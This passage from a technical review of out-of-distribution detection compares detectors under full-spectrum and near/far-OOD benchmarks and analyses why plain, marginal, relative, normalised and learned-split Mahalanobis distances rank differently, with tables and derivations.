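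On near-OOD data, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC. The table compares the standard averages with full-spectrum averages calculated from the results for each test set in *Ranked Activation Shift*. All figures are AUROCs (%) for the same ResNet-50. GradNorm scores an input by the size of a gradient in the last layer.

| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Near, shifted ID images only | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
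|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 56.6 | 39 | 89.5 | 73.4 |
| KNN | 71.1 | 51.8 | 34 | 90.2 | 76.0 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 60.5 | 45 | 95.7 | 86.7 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 46.0 | 38 | 74.3 | 67.0 |

The "shifted ID images only" column follows from the other two near columns. The full-spectrum ID set has 45,000 ordinary images and 50,000 shifted ones, and the AUROC for a mixed ID set is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts:

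$$A_{\text{full}} = \frac{45\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + 50\,A_{\text{shifted}}}{95}$$

Solving for $A_{\text{shifted}}$ gives 47% for MSP. So when MSP compares an altered image of a known class with an ordinary image of an unknown class, it rates the unknown class as more familiar slightly more than half the time. KNN makes this error about two times in three, so it handles shifted images worse than its drop from 71 to 52 suggests.

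Changing only the inputs that a detector must accept also changes the ranking, even though the network and the OOD data stay the same. Among the same 19 post-hoc detectors, GradNorm ranks thirteenth on near-OOD data in the standard test and first in the full-spectrum test.

Averages over all five OOD sets obscure this. ASH has the highest average in the full-spectrum results, at 76.25%, because of its scores on the far sets. On SSB-Hard it scores 54.66%, below GradNorm's 61.33%. KNN scores 43.78% on SSB-Hard and 90.29% on Textures. *Ranked Activation Shift* proposes RAS, a method that replaces an input's feature values with a typical ID set of values in the same rank order, then computes the energy score. RAS improved on plain energy by more than five points on far-OOD data but by less than one on near-OOD data.

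Changes to training helped more on near-OOD data. The score of MOS, which trains the network on groups of related classes, fell only from 72.85% to 66.17%, which left it ahead of every post-hoc detector applied to the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues' best full-spectrum result on near-OOD data was 69.66%. They trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each image, and scored with SHE, which compares features with a stored template for each class. AugMix raised SHE's result by 8.45 points on near-OOD data but barely changed it on far-OOD data.

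Newer detectors often rely on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *ClusterMine* (2025) presents one such detector and reports that it is robust to most of the shifts applied to ImageNet's ID images. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Liu, Chang and colleagues present a different kind of detector, CoOD. A language model first lists the visible parts of each class, such as the handle and body of a bucket. CoOD then scores how well each part of the image matches its description and whether the parts are arranged as in stored training images.

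One test of CoOD used ObjectNet, whose photographs show familiar objects from odd angles and against cluttered backgrounds. The 104 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet served as ID data, and the OOD data were scenes, plants and textures. When ObjectNet photographs replaced ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, CoOD's AUROC fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, and its FPR95 rose from 10.0% to 23.9%. Of the 17 methods and variants tested on unmodified CLIP, nine had a lower AUROC on ObjectNet, but seven had a higher one. The maximum logit's AUROC rose from 81.3% to 92.8%. It was well behind MCM, a CLIP version of MSP, on the ImageNet photographs, but ahead of MCM on ObjectNet.

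A harder test in the same study sets the two kinds of shift against each other. All the ID images are shifted pictures of 314 ImageNet classes, including sketches and renditions, and all the OOD images are ordinary ImageNet photographs of the other 686 classes. A detector that relies on appearance will tend to label the ID images as OOD and the OOD images as ID. CoOD reached 79.6%, compared with 69.0% for the best earlier method. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the shifted ID images, CoOD still accepted 58.1% of the OOD images. It is also slow, processing 1.5 images per second compared with 89 for MCM.

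### What a detector ought to flag

Full-spectrum evaluation treats a flagged blurred dog as a mistake. Not everyone agrees. Some researchers want detectors to flag only new classes, others want them to flag any departure from the training data, and others only the inputs that the model will get wrong. For an animal classifier, these rules give different verdicts:

| Input | Flag new classes | Flag any departure | Flag errors |
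|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog photograph, classified correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary dog photograph, misclassified | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Blurred dog, classified correctly | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Blurred dog, misclassified | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Car | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Zhang and colleagues argue for flagging only new classes. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new. If a system withholds its answer on flagged inputs, flagging blurred images would also lose the benefit of a classifier that copes well with blur. *COOkeD* takes the same position, arguing that the classifier should be able to handle shifted images of known classes. Its detector had an AUROC of only 50.8% in the harder test by Liu and colleagues.

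The argument for flagging any departure is about reliability. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch covariate shift because it can make a network's output unreliable. It tests them on BROAD, a benchmark that includes adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. An altered image of a dog still shows a dog, but few operators would want the system to accept it without warning. Anthony and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, where ink and colour charts on skin photographs lower the classifier's performance and do not show up in the image's metadata. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also counts both kinds of shift as OOD, but argues that detectors should tell them apart because they call for different remedies; noise, for example, can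 be removed.

The full-spectrum results raise a problem for both camps. The ResNet-50's accuracy was 76.18% on ordinary ImageNet images and 54.35% on the full-spectrum ID set, which implies, by the same weighting as above, about 35% on the shifted images. A detector that accepted all the shifted images, as the full-spectrum rule requires, would let through a wrong prediction about two times in three, while one that flagged them all would discard thousands of correct predictions.

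Lin and colleagues describe a move in recent research towards failure detection, which counts misclassified inputs as OOD and correctly classified ones as ID. One argument for this approach is that a robust model may handle a shift on which a weaker one should abstain. The drawback is that the correct label then depends on the classifier. Two networks that make different mistakes have different OOD sets, so their detectors are not evaluated on the same task. The rule also flags mistakes on ordinary images, which have nothing to do with a change of distribution.

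Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, look for a middle course, in which a shift matters to the extent that it affects the model's output. Let $p$ be the density of the training data and $f$ one output of the model, such as the probability of the predicted class. At each input $x$, TASTE computes

$$T = \nabla f \cdot \nabla \log p + \Delta f$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the directions in which a small change to the input changes the output most. The gradient $\nabla \log p$ points towards more typical inputs, and $\Delta f$ is the sum of the output's second derivatives. Under mild conditions, the whole expression averages zero over the training data. Over test data with density $q$, it averages

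$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[T] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\nabla f \cdot (\nabla \log p - \nabla \log q)\big]$$

The right-hand side is large only if the data have moved in directions that affect the output.

In a two-dimensional experiment by Kozyra and Reinert, the training data are a standard Gaussian cloud, the quantity to predict is $x_2 - x_1$, and the test data are the same cloud moved 10 units in some direction. For the exact predictor $f = x_2 - x_1$, moving the cloud by $(m_1, m_2)$ gives an average TASTE value of $m_1 - m_2$. Ten units along $(1,1)$ gives 0, and ten units along $(1,-1)$ gives about 14.1. The prediction error and TASTE value of a small neural network followed the same pattern. The density $p$ alone cannot distinguish these moves, since both take the data equally far from the centre.

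However, TASTE gives 14.1 for the second move even with the exact predictor, which makes no errors wherever the cloud goes. The method measures whether a shift affects the output, not whether the output is wrong. The two coincided for the trained network because it extrapolated badly in the direction that affected the output. They also coincided on handwritten digits, where moving a digit across the frame changed neither accuracy nor the TASTE value, while rotating it lowered accuracy and raised the value.

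TASTE's results on standard benchmarks are mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, TASTE had an AUROC of 61.93% on CIFAR-10-C, just below energy's 62.56%. On five ordinary OOD datasets, it had a lower AUROC than energy (76.47% against 85.20%) but a better FPR95 (56.77% against 66.83%). CIFAR-10-C is a poor test of what TASTE is for because it counts every corrupted image as OOD, including those the classifier still gets right, so a detector that correctly ignored harmless corruption would score worse. TASTE also needs a separate model to estimate $\nabla \log p$, and Kozyra and Reinert offer no simple check that the estimate is good enough. The guarantee of a zero average holds for a whole dataset and does not make the result for any single image reliable.

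### The same distinction in text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al., 2021) divides shifts in text in a similar way. Background shift changes features that do not determine the label, such as topic or style, while semantic shift introduces new classes. For a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, restaurant reviews are a background shift.

"Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them" (Arora et al., 2021) compares two families of detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. Calibration methods use the classifier's confidence, as MSP does, and density methods use the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Density methods consistently did better than calibration methods on background shift and worse on semantic shift. A likely reason is that a language model's probability depends on every word, including the many that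 are irrelevant to the class, whereas a classifier's confidence depends mainly on the words that separate the classes. Which family ranks first therefore depends on the mix of shifts in the benchmark, as with images.

Later work on text has refined how benchmarks test semantic shift. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) studies linked documents, such as papers that cite one another, and withholds between 10% and 40% of the classes as OOD data. A language model selects classes that either resemble the remaining ones or differ clearly from them. For example, machine-learning papers share vocabulary and citation patterns with papers on computing theory but not with writing on music. Because all the documents come from the same document network, the semantic distance varies with less change of source than in a comparison between CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

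For large language models, the distinction is harder to apply. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that extensive training data give these models some resilience to mild covariate shift, but that performance can fall abruptly with a new language or highly specialised jargon. It also describes a change that fits neither definition, in which a word that used to signal a negative opinion becomes slang for a positive one. The text and the list of classes stay the same but the correct label changes, so no detector that looks only at the input could identify the shift.

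Models that take both images and text have no fixed list of classes, and their developers often keep the training data private. Lin and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify that a class is new to such a model. Their benchmark instead contains about 40,000 pairs of an image and an everyday category, in which the object is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form. They select pairs by finding objects that models like CLIP match poorly with their names, and people then check the selection. The benchmark therefore resembles a test of failure detection, since whether an object is included depends partly on how well existing models recognise it.

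## Why three Mahalanobis distances rank differently on near and far data

Three versions of the Mahalanobis distance differ only in how they use the class labels, yet their ranking changes between benchmarks. Comparing them is useful because unrelated detectors differ in so many ways that a comparison rarely shows why one performs better. In *Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation*, Huang, van Amersfoort and Gal (2021) computed all three distances from the same features of Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Each AUROC (%) is a mean over five networks.

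| Distance | SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 97.96 | 75.75 |
| Marginal | 96.07 | 60.10 |
| Relative | 95.43 | 90.97 |

The relative distance comes last on SVHN and first on CIFAR-100, where it leads by 15 points.

The class-conditional distance is the score of Lee and colleagues, called the plain distance below. It measures how far the features $h$ lie from the nearest class mean, using the within-class covariance $\Sigma$. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, dropped the labels and fitted a single Gaussian to all the training features, which gives the marginal distance:

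$$S_{\text{marg}}(x) = -(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the training features and $\Sigma_0$ is their total covariance, which includes the spread between classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtracted the marginal score from the plain one:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = S_{\text{Maha}}(x) - S_{\text{marg}}(x)$$

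A high relative score means the features fit one class much better than they fit the training data as a whole. The idea comes from likelihood ratios, in which a second model accounts for the background that all inputs share.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, goes the other way and uses the labels more. It gives each class its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ and adds up the class densities, weighted by each class's share $\pi_c$ of the training data:

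$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Huang and colleagues list DDU among the methods that do poorly on near-OOD data, but Mukhoti and colleagues reported 91.34% on CIFAR-100 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. They used the same architecture but trained it differently, with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between inputs, so the separate covariances may not fully explain that result. Separate covariances also need more data than a shared one, since each matrix is estimated from only one class's images.

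### Where the plain and marginal distances cancel

The reversal in the table follows largely from the algebra of the two covariance matrices. The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus the spread of the class means. With $N_c$ of the $N$ training images in class $c$,

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top$$

Now rescale the features to $u = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$, so that the within-class covariance becomes the identity. Any rotation leaves the identity unchanged, so we can choose axes along which the spread of the class means is also diagonal. Let $m_{cj}$ be the position of class $c$'s mean on axis $j$, and let $\beta_j$ be the variance of the class means along that axis. The total variance there is $1+\beta_j$, and the two squared distances are

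$$D_c = \sum_j (u_j - m_{cj})^2, \qquad D_0 = \sum_j \frac{u_j^2}{1+\beta_j}$$

On an axis where all the class means coincide, every $m_{cj}$ is zero and so is $\beta_j$. Both sums then contain the same term, $u_j^2$, and the subtraction removes it exactly:

$$D_c - D_0 = \sum_{j:\,\beta_j>0} \left[(u_j-m_{cj})^2 - \frac{u_j^2}{1+\beta_j}\right]$$

The class means, weighted by class size, average to zero in these coordinates, so ten of them span at most nine dimensions. The Wide ResNet's relative distance therefore depends on at most nine directions in its 640-dimensional feature space. This holds whenever both covariances come from the same training features and $\Sigma$ has an inverse, even if the features aren't Gaussian.

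Linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier, uses these nine directions to tell the classes apart. Huang and colleagues describe the relative distance as keeping the class-relevant features and dropping the class-irrelevant ones. This observation led them to propose learning how to split the features.

The marginal distance does nearly the opposite, keeping the 631 directions at full weight and dividing each squared coordinate in the other nine by $1+\beta_j$, which is large when the classes are well separated. On those nine axes, an image that falls between two classes can even lie closer to the overall mean than ID images do, so the marginal distance makes it look unusually typical there. This would affect CIFAR-100 images that mix the traits of a cat and a dog, for example. The plain distance weights all 640 directions equally.

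### What the subtraction gains and loses

Ren and colleagues showed the gain with a simulation. Their data had 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two ID classes had means of −1 and +1 on the first feature and identical distributions on all the others. The OOD points had means of −3 and +3 on the first feature, eight standard deviations beyond the nearest class mean. This gap adds 64 to an OOD point's expected squared distance. But the other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every point, ID or OOD, and this sum varies between points with a standard deviation of about 45. The plain distance had an AUROC of 83.13%, while the relative distance separated the groups perfectly.

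The loss appears if the OOD points move eight standard deviations along one of the other features instead. The plain distance would detect them about as well as before, since it treats all the rescaled directions alike, but the relative distance's detection performance would fall to about 50%.

Real near-OOD data resemble the simulation. Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and split the plain distance into contributions from the principal axes of the within-class covariance. OOD images lay farther out than ID images along the 120 axes with the largest variance, but about equally far out along the rest. Keeping only the top 76 axes raised the AUROC from about 75% to 79.72%, the best result for any cut-off. The relative distance reached about 81% without a cut-off to tune. The number of axes, 120, need not match the 99 directions that can separate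 100 classes, because axes with large within-class variance are not necessarily the ones that separate the classes.

On SVHN, by contrast, Kamoi and Kobayashi found more of the useful information outside the top nine axes. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the plain distance had an AUROC of 88.09% when restricted to those nine axes and 94.05% when restricted to the other 503, slightly above the 93.92% for all 512. The marginal distance, which uses no labels, also scored 93.92%.

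Those 503 axes hold little information that a classifier needs. In a related test, Kamoi and Kobayashi applied principal component analysis to the features without subtracting the class means. A linear classifier on the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, as good as one on all 512. A classifier on the remaining 503 was only 20.5% accurate, though this was above the 10% expected by chance, so those components still held some information about the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis distance works because of information the classifier hardly uses, and that it should combine well with ODIN, which relies on classifier confidence. Combining the two improved most of their results.

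However, none of their tests paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, so they did not reveal the marginal distance's weakness on near-OOD data. Ren and colleagues later tested that distance with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and it scored 52.88%, barely above chance.

SVHN is only a mild test of what the relative distance loses. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in the nine class-relevant directions as well as in the others, so the relative distance still reaches an AUROC of 95.43%. But it orders 4.57% of pairs wrongly, more than twice the plain distance's 2.04%.

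### When the relative distance helps

Ren and colleagues compared the plain and relative distances on image, text and genetic data, always with OOD data close to the ID data. The genetic task has ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones, identified from sequences of 250 DNA letters. In the text task, CLINC, a model must recognise requests that a dialogue system is not built to handle. The table shows most of their AUROCs (%). ViT is a vision transformer, BERT is a language model, and "pre-trained" means that the network was not fine-tuned on the task's classes, so it had no MSP score.

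| ID data / OOD data | Network | Plain | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, from scratch | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ViT, pre-trained | 67.19 | 79.91 | – |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, from scratch | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ViT, pre-trained | 84.88 | 89.73 | – |
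| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ViT, fine-tuned | 99.87 | 98.82 | 99.50 |
| Bacteria | Convolutional network, from scratch | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| Bacteria | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |
| CLINC | BERT, pre-trained | 75.48 | 91.98 | – |
| CLINC | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |

The relative distance does best in every comparison on networks trained from scratch or only pre-trained. Its lead over MSP is small on the CIFAR pairs, so part of its success there is only catching up with the simplest baseline. After fine-tuning, the plain distance is slightly ahead on every task in the table except the bacteria, three of the four. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the disruptive class-irrelevant features, which would leave little for the subtraction to correct.

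During the bacteria network's training, the plain distance reached 66.19% after 50,000 steps and then fell to 53.10% by step 500,000, although the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

The Wide ResNet results make the size of the reversal uncertain. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues measured 88.49% with the plain distance, while Huang and colleagues measured 75.75% with the same architecture. The relative distance scored similarly in both studies, at 89.71% and 90.97%, so its gain over the plain distance was 1.2 points in the first and 15.2 in the second. The plain distance likely varies more because only it depends on class-irrelevant directions. The classification loss does little to constrain these directions, so their contents can vary with the training recipe.

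### Normalised features

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of the plain distance's trouble to the length of the feature vector. They examined 44 ImageNet networks and found that in most of those they inspected closely, feature length varied far more, within and between classes, than a shared Gaussian shape would allow. Longer vectors got larger distances, whether the image was ID or OOD.

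One test on SwinV2-B, a transformer, rescaled only the features of images from NINCO, a near-OOD set. At the 95% threshold, the plain distance rejected every NINCO image when the feature lengths were doubled, and accepted every one when they were halved or shrunk to zero. This sensitivity to length also explains some failures on easy data, since plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors. In ten of 17 sets of such synthetic images, the plain distance wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images for this network.

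The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a test input. The KNN score already does this. Müller and Hein call the result Mahalanobis++, and it passed all 17 synthetic tests. The table gives the average FPR95 (%) over the 44 networks; lower is better.

| Distance | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.5 | 29.1 |
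| Relative | 58.8 | 30.5 |
| Plain, normalised | 52.9 | 23.0 |
| Relative, normalised | 53.3 | 29.3 |

Without normalisation, the relative distance is again better than the plain distance on near-OOD data and worse on far-OOD data, though the reversal is weaker. With normalisation, the plain distance matches the relative one on near-OOD data and clearly beats it on far-OOD data. So for these networks, much of the noise that the subtraction removed came from varying feature lengths, and dividing by the length removes it with less harm to far-OOD detection. The cancellation still applies to normalised features, which fits the relative distance's weaker results on far-OOD data. Near-OOD detection is still poor, since even the best of the four distances accepts more than half of the near-OOD images.

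The number of classes also weakens the reversal on ImageNet. A thousand classes can span 999 directions, and SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, so only 25 directions are certain to cancel exactly. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so at least 1,049 directions cancel. On ResNet-50, the relative distance improved near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6% but nearly doubled far-OOD FPR95, from 32.2% to 61.2%. The number of canceled directions doesn't determine the loss by itself, though. ConvNeXtV2-L has 1,536 features, so at least 537 directions cancel, but its far-OOD result hardly changed (27.9% against 27.4%).

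Other recent results support changing how the plain distance models the features. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, compared 16 existing detectors on two CIFAR-100 and three ImageNet networks. Normalisation raised the plain distance's average AUROC from 74.5% to 83.6%, the highest of the 16, and improved it on all five networks. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) keeps the distance but adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically, and reports better near-OOD detection on OpenOOD with both the plain and the relative distance.

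Normalisation made the average FPR95 worse on three of Müller and Hein's 44 networks. Two of the three are vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, and their feature lengths already varied little. Another network, fine-tuned from an augreg checkpoint with different settings, classified slightly better than its counterpart, but with the plain distance it accepted 77.4% of near-OOD images, compared with 44.6% for the counterpart. Normalisation lowered the 77.4% to 56.8%.

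The remaining exception is ResNet-50. Like the subtraction, normalisation helped on near-OOD data, where FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4%, but hurt on far-OOD data, where it rose from 32.2% to 43.0%. For that network, the length of the feature vector made near-OOD data harder to detect but helped detect far-OOD data.

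## Splitting features into class-relevant and class-irrelevant parts

The relative distance discards the directions that do not separate the classes, which helps it on CIFAR-100 but hurts it on SVHN. Huang and colleagues proposed keeping both groups of directions but scoring them separately. They hypothesized that near-OOD images can be detected mainly through class-relevant features, while class-irrelevant features are more useful for far-OOD images. A single distance over all the features mixes the two groups, so the features that haven't changed add noise to the signal from those that have.

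They illustrate this with points in a plane. Two ID classes are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), so only the horizontal axis separates them. One OOD cloud is centred at (1.6, 0), shifted horizontally from the nearer class, and another at (3, 1.4), shifted vertically. The plain distance had an AUROC of 94% on each cloud. Distance along the horizontal axis alone reached 98% on the horizontally shifted cloud but 36% on the other. Distance along the vertical axis alone reached 34% on the horizontally shifted cloud and 98% on the other. Some results fall below 50% because the OOD clouds are tighter than the ID classes, so along an axis where a cloud has not shifted, its points tend to lie closer to the class centre than ID points do.

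### Conditions for an ideal split

Call the class-relevant part of the features $h_{\text{cls}}$ and the remainder $h_{\text{rest}}$. Huang and colleagues state their conditions in terms of mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. With $y$ as the class label, they require

$$I(h_{\text{rest}};\,y)=0, \qquad I(h_{\text{cls}};\,h_{\text{rest}}\mid y)=0$$

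So $h_{\text{rest}}$ must contain no information about the class, and among images of one class, neither part may help predict the other. $h_{\text{cls}}$ must also hold everything the features contain about the class and as little else as possible, because otherwise one could put all the features into $h_{\text{cls}}$ and leave $h_{\text{rest}}$ empty.

The two equations already guarantee that $h_{\text{cls}}$ keeps all the information about the class. The information that $h_{\text{rest}}$ carries about $h_{\text{cls}}$ and $y$ together can be expanded in two ways:

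$$I(h_{\text{rest}};y)+I(h_{\text{rest}};h_{\text{cls}}\mid y)=I(h_{\text{rest}};h_{\text{cls}})+I(h_{\text{rest}};y\mid h_{\text{cls}})$$

Under these conditions, the left side is zero. Mutual information cannot be negative, so both terms on the right are also zero. The two parts are therefore independent, and $h_{\text{rest}}$ gives no further information about the class once $h_{\text{cls}}$ is known.

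The requirement that $h_{\text{cls}}$ contain "as little else as possible" is harder to make exact. Huang and colleagues express it as minimising $I(h_{\text{cls}};h)$, but for continuous features this quantity is typically infinite when one vector is computed exactly from the other. In practice, they gave $h_{\text{cls}}$ ten dimensions, one per class.

### PCA and the learned split

Their simpler method is principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by how much the training features vary along them. The leading components become $h_{\text{cls}}$ and the others become $h_{\text{rest}}$. PCA does not use the labels, so it works only if the differences between classes are also the largest source of variation. That is plausible for a trained classifier: in the network that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, nine components were enough to classify as accurately as all 512. Huang and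 colleagues warn that PCA may do worse on features from a network that was not trained to classify.

The learned version leaves the classifier frozen and passes its 640 features through another map $F_\theta$, which also has 640 outputs. The first ten outputs are $h_{\text{cls}}$ and the other 630 are $h_{\text{rest}}$. The map must be invertible so that it can't meet the conditions by discarding information.

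For this map, Huang and colleagues used the design from *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018). Each block adds a correction to its input, $x \mapsto x+g(x)$. If the corrections for two different inputs always differ by less than the inputs do, the two inputs can never produce the same output, and the block is invertible. To enforce this, Behrmann and colleagues estimate how much each weight matrix inside $g$ can stretch a vector, and shrink the matrix if the estimate exceeds a chosen coefficient below 1. Huang and colleagues used four layers and a coefficient of 0.9.

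They trained the map with the independence cross-entropy loss from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid h_{\text{cls}})+\log q_\phi(y\mid h_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the softmax of the ten values in $h_{\text{cls}}$, so $-\log p_\theta$ is the ordinary classification loss. Lowering it moves information about the class into $h_{\text{cls}}$.

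The term $\log q_\phi$ comes from a "nuisance classifier", which predicts the class from $h_{\text{rest}}$. Training adjusts the classifier's weights $\phi$ to raise this term, so the classifier learns to predict the class as well as it can. Training also adjusts the map's parameters $\theta$ to lower the term, which removes from $h_{\text{rest}}$ the information the classifier was using.

If both classifiers give the correct class a probability of 0.9, the terms are 0.105 and −0.105, which cancel. If the map then removes all class information from $h_{\text{rest}}$, the nuisance classifier can do no better than assign 0.1 to each of ten equally common classes. Its term falls to $\log 0.1 = -2.30$, and the total falls to about −2.20. The map cannot keep the total much lower, because the nuisance classifier can always go back to assigning equal probabilities.

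The connection to the condition $I(h_{\text{rest}};y)=0$ is a bound:

$$I(h_{\text{rest}};y)\;\ge\;H(y)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(y\mid h_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before seeing any features, which is 2.30 for ten equally common classes. If the nuisance classifier gives each of these classes the same probability, the right side is zero. But the right side is only a lower bound, so a value of zero does not prove that the class information is gone. Jacobsen and colleagues show that the two sides are equal if the nuisance classifier models the class probabilities perfectly.

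Huang and colleagues' nuisance classifier is only a linear map. After 3,000 training steps, its test accuracy was 11.2%, close to the 10% expected by chance, while $h_{\text{cls}}$ gave 96.12%. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from representations, proves that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess if and only if all the class means are equal. The 11.2% is good evidence that the class means nearly coincide in $h_{\text{rest}}$, but the classes could still differ in spread or shape. For example, the two concentric spheres that Jacobsen and colleagues use as a test problem have the same mean but can be separated perfectly by radius.

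Class information can remain in the nuisance part even with a stronger nuisance classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues used one with three layers on handwritten digits. When they then trained a new classifier on the nuisance part, its error was 27.70%, so it still recognised 72% of the digits. The corresponding error after ordinary training was 0.34%, so the loss removed a great deal of class information, but the error remained well below chance level. Huang and colleagues do not report such a check.

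They also left out a likelihood term that Jacobsen and colleagues had added to make the two parts independent. They argue that independence follows from the other conditions, but they only sketch the argument, and it assumes those conditions hold exactly.

### Results on SVHN and CIFAR-100

Huang and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis score on each part of the split features and averaged the two, which ranks images exactly as summing them does. The table gives their AUROCs (%) with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

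| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance, all features | 97.96 | 75.75 | 86.86 |
| Relative distance | 95.43 | 90.97 | 93.20 |
| PCA, leading components | 94.59 | 90.20 | 92.39 |
| PCA, remaining components | 98.23 | 83.77 | 91.00 |
| PCA, sum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 93.92 |
| Learned, class-relevant part | 96.14 | 90.46 | 93.30 |
| Learned, class-irrelevant part | 98.08 | 76.14 | 87.11 |
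| Learned, sum | 98.41 | 89.95 | 94.18 |

The results for the separate parts support the hypothesis. The class-relevant part is 14 points better than the class-irrelevant part on CIFAR-100 and two points worse on SVHN. The plain distance performs almost the same as the class-irrelevant part on both datasets, as one would expect if 630 directions outweigh the other ten.

The learned sum performs best on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 the relative distance beats it by a point and both class-relevant parts beat it by smaller margins. Its overall lead comes from the last column, which isn't a separate test because each figure there is the average of the SVHN and CIFAR-100 figures. A different mixture of the two datasets could change the order, though the learned sum stays ahead of the relative distance as long as SVHN supplies more than about a quarter of the OOD images.

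PCA comes close to the learned split without adversarial training. Its sum trails the learned split's by 0.46 points on SVHN and 0.05 on CIFAR-100. Huang and colleagues give no intervals for these five-network means, so it is unclear whether these gaps are real. The study also includes only one architecture and one ID dataset.

The 14-point gain over the plain distance on CIFAR-100 is too large to dismiss as noise, but it depends on an unusually weak baseline. Ren and colleagues report a higher result for the plain distance, and the gain over that result would be only 1.5 points.

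### Measuring how far a dataset lies in each part

Huang and colleagues also used the split to describe the OOD datasets themselves. For each part, they compared the distribution of Mahalanobis scores on ID test images, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the distribution on OOD images, $p_{\text{out}}$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d(\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}},\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}})=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{in}}\,\|\,p_{\text{out}}\big)$$

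The divergence is zero when the ID and OOD score distributions are identical and grows as ID scores become less likely under the OOD distribution. To make the parts comparable, the scores were standardized using the mean and standard deviation of the training scores. The divergence was then estimated from the distances between neighbouring scores.

SVHN lies 3.75 from CIFAR-10 in the class-relevant part and 4.09 in the class-irrelevant part. For CIFAR-100, the distances are 4.55 and 1.15. In both cases, the part with the larger distance also has the higher AUROC.

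However, a larger distance does not mean that a dataset is easier to detect. In the class-relevant part, CIFAR-100 has a larger distance than SVHN (4.55 against 3.75) but a lower AUROC (90.46% against 96.14%). The agreement between KL divergence and AUROC within each dataset is not independent confirmation either, because both summarise the same pairs of score distributions. Computing the distances also requires a sample of the OOD data, so they can explain a result afterwards but cannot be used to choose which part to trust on unknown inputs.

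They are more informative class by class. Huang and colleagues tested the ten digits of SVHN and the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 one at a time and described three patterns:

- SVHN digits are much farther from CIFAR-10 in the class-irrelevant part, which is the better one for detecting them.
- Streetcars are close to CIFAR-10 in the class-relevant part, presumably because they resemble automobiles and trucks. Such classes are usually even closer in the class-irrelevant part, so the class-relevant score is still the better choice.
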